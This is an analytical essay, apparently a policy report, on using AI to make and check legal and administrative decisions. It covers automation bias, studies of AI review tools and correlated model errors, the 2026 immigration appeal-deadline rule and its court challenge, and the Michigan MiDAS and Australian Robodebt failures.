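Automation bias makes reviewers more likely to miss what the software misses. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of mammogram reading in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

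If legal reviewers reacted in the same way, someone who usually catches 80% of errors would catch only about 40% of those the software had missed. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the reviewer's misses and the software's, so 12% of errors would get past both instead of 4%. The effect could be smaller in law, where a reviewer can often check a claim against a document, or larger when the reviewer has only a few minutes.

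The evidence on judges is more indirect. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite a laboratory experiment on sentencing in which an arbitrary number influenced the sentence at least as much as precedent did. They suggest that a judge who asks a chatbot about sentencing could anchor on its answer without noticing.

They also describe a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome first and then asked a language model to write the justification. This avoids anchoring, but the model's arguments always support what the judge has already decided, so the judge has little reason to look for mistakes in them. Having reviewers record a provisional answer before they see the software's would therefore not be enough if they then let the software write their reasons.

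Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to AI mostly in hard cases. Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, consulted chatbots about whether an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping after thinking about it for "hours and hours (and hours)". If Nielsen and colleagues are right, judges will rely on AI most when they are least able to check it, and when it may be more likely to fail. This is still a hypothesis, and the survey of federal judges found legal research to be the most common use.

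People are sometimes right to follow a machine. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study in which only about 10% of judges outperformed a tool that predicts reoffending. Agreement with software alone is therefore a poor measure of automation bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations, which includes the times they were right to agree. A better test would be whether people who saw the software's advice did worse on the cases it got wrong than people who didn't see it.

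### An assistant that shows its sources

Worledge and colleagues ran that test with their AI tool for default judgments. The tool uses a language model to check whether a debt collector's papers meet each legal requirement and highlights the passages that support its answer. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes per case.

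The students who had the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about 13 seconds (26%) less. The gains varied widely. An asterisk in the table marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Requirement | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool | Reduction in errors | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
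| Evidence of the debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Date of last payment, and suit filed in time | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Proof of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 44%* | 18%* |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 60%* | 7%* |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 57%* | 30% |
| Amount requested no higher than in the complaint | 90% | 91% | 5%* | 24% |

The tool helped most when students had to search many pages for a particular fact. It saved little time on proof of the debtor's agreement, which is usually in one place, or on the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning.

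Accuracy in this table counts false alarms as well as missed defects, and most of the improvement in the first three rows came from fewer false alarms. For a defendant, the catch rate matters more. The published rates work out to 67 of 89 defects caught by students without the tool (75%) and 75 caught by students with it (84%). Six of those eight extra catches involved one requirement, the amount requested, where accuracy hardly changed because the students also raised a few more false alarms. For defects serious enough to bar judgment altogether, the count rose only from eight of 11 to nine. The tool seems to help reviewers catch more defects, but these numbers are too small to tell how many more.

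The students caught most of the tool's mistakes. They also accepted a few wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, so there was some automation bias, but it was small. On six of the seven requirements, students with the tool were slightly more accurate than either the tool or the unaided students, perhaps because people and software missed different things. However, their margins over the tool were not statistically significant. On the seventh requirement, the amount requested, the tool alone was more accurate than the students using it.

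The bias may have been small because the highlighted passages let students check an answer faster than they could have found it. Worledge and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting also keeps the whole file in front of the reader, which is a reason for VA to prefer tools that mark up a veteran's records over summary sheets.

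Court staff know the work far better than the students did, but they have about four minutes per case, where the students had ten, and no standard checklist. The unaided students rejected many more defective cases than the court had, so a real court might gain more from the tool than the experiment suggests. Its staff might also use the time saved to get through more files and stop opening the highlighted passages.

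### Software as the reviewer

An agency could also have AI check decisions after people make them. In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test for this from 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments. They altered some to include wrong or missing charges, prison terms that broke the sentencing rules, or fines outside the legal limits. They then asked 14 language models to detect, classify and correct the errors.

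Kimi-K2-Thinking had the highest raw accuracy on detection, classifying 92.3% of the judgments correctly. Sound and flawed judgments were not equally common, and its score falls to 84.2% when the two groups are weighted equally. Qwen3-Max scored higher on that measure, at 89.8%. Two models built for legal work came last, classifying 48% and 26% of the judgments correctly.

Correcting errors was much harder than detecting them. Even when told what type of error to fix, the best model produced the right correction 74% of the time. GPT-5.1 was 86% accurate at detection but produced the right correction only 51% of the time. A reviewer who trusted the proposed corrections would often replace one error with another. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

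A highly accurate model can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model flags 90% of flawed rulings and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and a court issues 1,000 rulings, of which 50 are flawed. The model flags 45 flawed rulings and 95 sound ones, so only about a third of its flags are right. A judge would still save a lot of work by reading 140 files instead of 1,000, provided she didn't assume that every flagged ruling was flawed.

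The test also gave the models a short statement of the facts, about 380 characters on average. They had to work out whether the judgment fitted those facts, but they had no evidence to check the facts against, so they could not have caught a mistake like the injured worker's overlooked scan.

Software is particularly bad at detecting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study that tested AI checkers on intact medical notes and on copies with a fact removed. Across eight designs, the checkers told the two apart little better than chance, though they were good at detecting added or changed facts. Telling them to look for completeness did not solve the problem. They improved only when they searched the note for each fact in the source. An agency that wanted software to find the missing scan would have to make it go through the whole medical file this way.

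Noticing an error doesn't guarantee that anything happens, as the corrected Mississippi order showed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to complete long tasks. In 72% of them, evidence against the mistake had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes attempts in which the agents recovered, so it can't show how often they catch mistakes, and an AI model did the labelling. But the result is a reason not to assume that a later agent will correct an earlier one just because it has the information to do so.

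### Nine models, two votes

The obvious response to shared error is to use models from different developers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much this helps, using nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, on examples that 100 people had labelled.

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of fully independent votes that would carry the same information:

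effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With nine models, the result is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8%. On two other sets of examples, the best single model beat the panel. Human annotators' errors overlapped less than the models' did.

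Some of these "errors" are really disagreements, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people interpret differently. The models are also no longer the newest, and deciding what a sentence implies is a much narrower task than reviewing a legal file. But the finding has held up elsewhere. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten AI judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the developer, the prompt or the training run did not eliminate the shared errors. Variety helped somewhat, since the average correlation was 0.24 between different models but 0.36–0.39 between models that differed only in a random setting during training.

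In the two-reviewer example, where each misses 20% of errors, about 8% would get past both if the correlation were 0.24, and about 10% if it were 0.39. A second model would therefore still catch about half or more of what the first one missed, which is worth having if it costs little. But an agency that assumed independence would expect only 4% of errors to get through.

A person who forms a view before reading an AI draft may be a better second check on it than another model. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the same experimental cases that human judges had decided, and the model followed precedent more strictly than they did. Whether that made it a better judge is debatable, but the result suggests that people and models err in different directions. Human judges also share weaknesses with one another, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, lists confirmation bias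 and hindsight bias among them.

An agency can run several models on each case and send the case to a person whenever the models disagree. In Kohli's main test, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 examples, so a person would have had to review the other 681. About 29 of the 319 unanimous answers were wrong, and nobody would have reviewed those. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that people also review a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, without seeing the models' answer. Reviewing a tenth of the unanimous answers this way would turn up about three of the 29 errors, enough to show an agency that its models can all agree on a wrong answer.

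## Whether correction comes before the harm is done

A reviewer can reverse a wrong decision too late to help. Someone may win an appeal after the government has deported them or a landlord has evicted them. A faulty system also keeps producing errors until somebody changes it, so the longer the first reversal takes, the more people will need one.

### One person's correction window

Reversing a decision helps only to the extent that it can still undo the harm. The injured warehouse worker can recover her money late, but a patient whose insurer refuses a place in a nursing facility needs the care that week. A reversal two months later doesn't restore the recovery she missed.

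Deportation is harder to classify. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that it is not automatically an irreparable harm, partly because people who win their cases afterwards can return. The government had told the Court that it helped them return, but in 2012 it admitted that its process for doing this had been less reliable than it had implied.

Faster decisions leave less time to correct errors only if the agency also enforces them sooner, for example when the software that finds a debt also starts collecting it. Appeals are slow even for well-resourced litigants. Mississippi waited 15 months from the restraining order for an appeals court ruling. If enforcement speeds up and appeals do not, more reversals will come too late to prevent the harm.

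### One fault, many decisions

Suppose a fault in an agency's software makes 2% of its decisions wrong, and the first binding reversal comes after 300 days. The number of errors by then is

errors = share affected × decisions per day × days to the first binding reversal

If 2% of an agency's decisions are wrong and a binding reversal takes 300 days, an agency making 100 decisions a day will make 600 errors before the reversal. An agency making 500 a day will make 3,000. To keep its total to 600, the faster agency would need a binding reversal within 60 days.

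Higher volume does bring the first appeal a little sooner. If one in 50 affected people appeals, the slower agency wrongs 50 people in 25 days and the faster one in five days. The faster agency could therefore get its reversal after 280 days instead of 300, which would only reduce its errors from 3,000 to 2,800.

Shavell's screening condition treats each decision as a separate dispute, so it doesn't capture how time matters here. The number of decisions made in a given period matters, not how long each one takes. If an agency halves its processing time but receives the same number of claims, it will make as many decisions a day as before once it has cleared its backlog. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed 21% more claims in fiscal year 2025, and an increase of that size would turn the 600 errors in this example into 726.

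An earlier first reversal can reduce total waiting time by more than it reduces the number of errors. If errors occur at a steady rate, the 3,000 people will have waited an average of 150 days when the reversal comes, or 450,000 days in total. If the reversal came after 150 days, 1,500 people would have waited an average of 75 days, or 112,500 days in total. Halving the time to the first reversal therefore cuts total waiting by three-quarters, provided the agency then promptly fixes the fault and corrects the earlier cases.

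### Ten days to appeal a deportation order

In February 2026 the US government tried to shorten the time available to correct many immigration decisions. The shorter time limit came from a rule, not from AI.

The interim rule *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (Executive Office for Immigration Review, 2026) cut the time to appeal an immigration judge's decision from 30 days to ten. Applicants still had 30 days to appeal most asylum denials because a statute requires it. They had only ten if the judge found them ineligible to apply, for instance because they had missed the one-year filing deadline.

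The Board would also dismiss nearly every appeal by default. A single member would dismiss the appeal unless that member referred it to the full Board and a majority of the permanent members voted within ten days of filing to take it. The dismissal order would be due within 15 days of filing, and the immigration judge's decision would then stand as the government's final decision.

The government's main reason was the backlog, which had grown from 37,285 appeals in 2015 to 202,946 in 2025. The Board completed 11,473 cases in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take more than four years even if no new appeals arrived. The government argued that the Board had become "simply a vessel for further delay", and that quick dismissals would let people reach a federal court without waiting years for a Board ruling that usually went against them.

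The government believes hiring more members wouldn't solve this. It cut the Board from 28 authorised members to 15 in 2025, and the Board then decided more cases with fewer people. That increase doesn't show whether the members read each case as carefully as before.

The government also said that the Board had sustained only 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits in about two years, or 0.2%. This figure leaves out remands, some of which the Board orders for reasons unrelated to any mistake. Fourteen former permanent and temporary members of the Board called the government's statistics "misleading, or perhaps entirely false", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which records changes in US immigration policy. Even if the 0.2% is accurate, a reversal rate does not show how often the judges were right.

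The rule's largest effect would be on when the government can deport someone. A removal order normally becomes final when the Board affirms it or the time to appeal runs out. That could take years under the old procedure but would take at most 25 days under the new one, with ten to file the appeal and 15 for the dismissal.

The person could then ask a federal appeals court to review the case. However, *New BIA Procedural Rules* (Sury, 2026) warns that the government can carry out a final order immediately unless a court blocks it. Sury, writing for the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, which trains immigrants' lawyers, advises them to apply in advance for admission to practice in the appeals court because it can take several weeks. A lawyer who waited for the dismissal before applying might not be able to request a stay before the client is deported.

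### The ruling and the second attempt

Five legal-aid and refugee organisations sued, and on 8 March 2026, the day before the rule was to take effect, Judge Randolph Moss struck down the rule's ten-day deadline, its default dismissals, and a provision under which people would have lost any argument they left out of their first notice of appeal.

Moss ruled on procedural grounds. Federal agencies must generally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it takes effect, and the government had not done so. It relied on an exemption for rules about an agency's internal procedure. In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), Moss, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, rejected that exemption because the government had fundamentally curtailed people's access to meaningful review. The time allowed was "so short as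 to foreclose effective opportunity" to argue a case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the ruling, also titled *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review*. Moss also rejected an exemption for foreign affairs.

Moss did not decide whether the government could adopt the same restrictions through the proper procedure. He let other parts of the rule take effect, including one that requires both sides to file their briefs at the same time. Five days later, the government confirmed that the 30-day deadline still applied.

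Valdez (2026) reports in *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December 17* that the government then considered 1,615 public comments and issued a final rule on 17 November. The rule restores all three provisions for decisions issued from 17 December 2026, and until then people still have 30 days to appeal. The government maintains that the comment period fixed the fault Moss found.

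On 23 November the Board also removed a safeguard. It had been able to accept a late appeal from someone with a good enough reason, but in *Matter of Gomez Pacheco* it overruled its own precedent and held that it has no power to do so. *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17* (Lerner, 2026), an immigration lawyer's guide, describes the combination as "a shorter deadline with no safety valve". *U.S. Revokes Key Protection for Immigration Appeals, Shortens Deadline to 10 Days* (Navarro, 2026) points out that the Justice Department had itself invoked the exception for late appeals six days before the ruling.

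Much of the work may move to the federal courts, as it did after the Board's streamlining in 2002. The government expects no significant rise in total court cases, because people who would have lost at the Board would have sued anyway, though it accepts that more may arrive each year. The former Board members expect a surge and warn that the courts will receive immigration judges' unedited oral decisions, without the Board's analysis, and will have to send many back. If they are right, quick dismissals would move the delay to a later stage, when people must separately ask not to be deported while they wait.

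### Michigan's fraud findings

Two older systems show how long a repeated fault can last. Both applied fairly simple rules, rather than modern AI, to very large numbers of people.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when the two didn't match, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

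The agency let the software decide alone for about 22 months, until August 2015, a few months after claimants sued in federal court. When it re-examined 22,427 of the automated findings, it withdrew 20,965, or 93%. That is roughly 950 false accusations a month. The agency didn't finish its wider review of fraud cases until 2017, so some people waited more than three years to clear their names.

Individual appeals could not have stopped the software's errors quickly. Many people learned they had been accused only when the state took their money, after the 30-day appeal period had ended. A successful appeal corrected that claimant's file but did not change the software.

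The deadline problem came up again in court. A Michigan appeals court threw out a class action in 2017 because the claimants had not acted within six months of the fraud notices. The state's Supreme Court revived the case in 2019, ruling that the six months began when the state took the claimants' property. Michigan agreed in 2022 to settle the case for $20 million.

### Why tribunal rulings did not stop Robodebt

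Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for longer, from July 2015 to November 2019. The government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 each time she claimed. The government treated such differences as grounds for a debt unless people could disprove them, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

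In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a welfare debt under the Robodebt scheme. The government had to show what the person had earned in each fortnight. Carney and other members reached the same conclusion in further cases, yet the scheme continued for another two years and eight months.

The tribunal's first-tier rulings bound the government only in the case at hand. The tribunal heard these cases in private and didn't normally publish its decisions, so the next person with the same problem couldn't find out about them. The government could have appealed to the tribunal's higher tier, which published its rulings, but it accepted its losses and kept using the method. A royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that the responsible departments had failed to act on the tribunal's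 decisions. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the proposed method might not be lawful.

The first court challenge, in February 2019, ended without a ruling on the method after the government reduced the claimant's debt to zero. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and that November the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, a week after it had stopped relying on averages alone. By then it had claimed at least A$1.7 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people.

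In the worked example, the errors continue until the first binding reversal. Robodebt's first clear defeat before the tribunal came after about 20 months, but a binding court order took 52. Most of that extra time was avoidable, because the later cases raised the same legal question Carney had already answered.

### Comparing the remedies

Four remedies deal with timing, and they work on different parts of the problem.

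| Remedy | Effect in a single case | Effect on a repeated fault | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic stay | Prevents harm during the appeal | Protects only people who appeal | Delays sound decisions too |
| Longer deadline | Helps if enforcement waits | Slightly more people appeal | A few weeks per case |
| Reopening similar cases | Often too late to prevent harm | Corrects past errors | Finding and rechecking files |
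| Reporting reversals | None | Prevents future errors if someone acts | Small |

Of these options, only an automatic stay reliably preserves a person's chance to have an error corrected before it does harm, but it also makes hopeless appeals attractive. In the earlier $10,000 dispute, a hopeless appeal was worth $1,000 and cost $3,000, so nobody filed it. If the delay is worth another $3,000 to the loser, the appeal is worth $4,000 and the loser files. The US government uses this reasoning when it complains about immigration appeals.

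Whether a stay is justified depends on how often appeals succeed and how much harm a wrong order does if it is carried out before being corrected. If one appeal in 448 succeeds, as the government's figures imply, an automatic stay delays 447 sound orders for each wrong one it suspends. The stay is worthwhile only if carrying out a wrong order does more than 447 times as much harm as delaying a sound one. If 5% of appeals deserve to succeed, that threshold falls to 19. When someone faces torture on return, a delay of a few weeks could be justified even at the threshold of 447. A four-year delay is much harder to defend, so automatic stays work best alongside fast review.

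Longer deadlines would add little delay by comparison. Restoring the 30-day limit would add at most 20 days to an immigration appeal, about 1% of the time the Board needs to clear its backlog. The shorter deadline can therefore do little to speed up the queue unless it causes some people to miss it. The government says electronic filing makes 30 days unnecessary, but finding a lawyer and raising the fee take longer than submitting the form. Only 33% of people in deportation cases had a lawyer in 2024, according to the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, and Sury puts the appeal fee at $1,030. The Executive Office for Immigration Review conceded that ten days may make it harder to find a lawyer but judged that timely decisions mattered more.

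The current appeal deadlines don't reflect how reversible the decisions are. The injured worker has 60 days to appeal a denial, though the agency can later repay the full amount, while many people facing deportation will have ten. A sensible rule would allow more time to appeal decisions that are harder to reverse, and would put enforcement on hold until the deadline passed.

Stays and deadlines don't stop a faulty system from running. To repair the damage, the agency has to reopen the other cases with the same fault, and how much work that takes depends on its records. In the example with 500 decisions a day, the agency makes 150,000 decisions in 300 days. If it logged which files contained the kind of scan that causes the errors, it can reopen only the 3,000 wrong decisions. If it didn't, staff must check all 150,000. At ten minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years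 of full-time work for one person.

Telling the people who run the system about each reversal costs far less and could end the fault sooner. But Robodebt's managers continued the scheme after the rulings against them, and an analyst at the Department of Veterans Affairs reported the fault in the death-benefit letters in 2020 without getting it fixed. Agencies would therefore also need a duty to respond to these reports. For example, an agency that loses on a point affecting other cases could have 60 days either to appeal to a body whose ruling would bind it or to stop using the method. In the 500-a-day example, ending the fault a month sooner would prevent about 300 errors.

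### The cost of waiting

Delay also harms people whose cases are decided correctly. Suppose 600 of 1,000 disability claimants are entitled to benefits, and new software cuts the wait from 200 days to 100 but wrongly refuses 20 of the 600. The other 580 save a total of 58,000 days. If the 20 each take another 850 days to win on appeal, they wait 950 days instead of 200, a total loss of 15,000 days. The software reduces the total wait, but the harm falls on a few people, who may lose their homes while they appeal, and any who never appeal lose their benefits for good.

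Some immigrants would gain from the new rule for the same reason. When an immigration judge lets someone stay and the government appeals, that person can wait years for the result. Default dismissal applies to the government's appeals too, and the government can't appeal further to a federal court, so most of these people would have a final answer within 15 days. People with strong cases that the Board would have rejected would also reach a court sooner, if they could avoid deportation long enough to benefit.

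Slowing every decision to protect the few who are wronged would therefore be a poor trade. An agency could instead act on favourable decisions at once and delay only the enforcement of adverse ones. Michigan could have paid claims as quickly as its software allowed and still waited for a person to check each fraud finding before taking anyone's wages. However, an agency that pays quickly will sometimes pay too much, and then have to decide whether to pursue people who have already spent the money.
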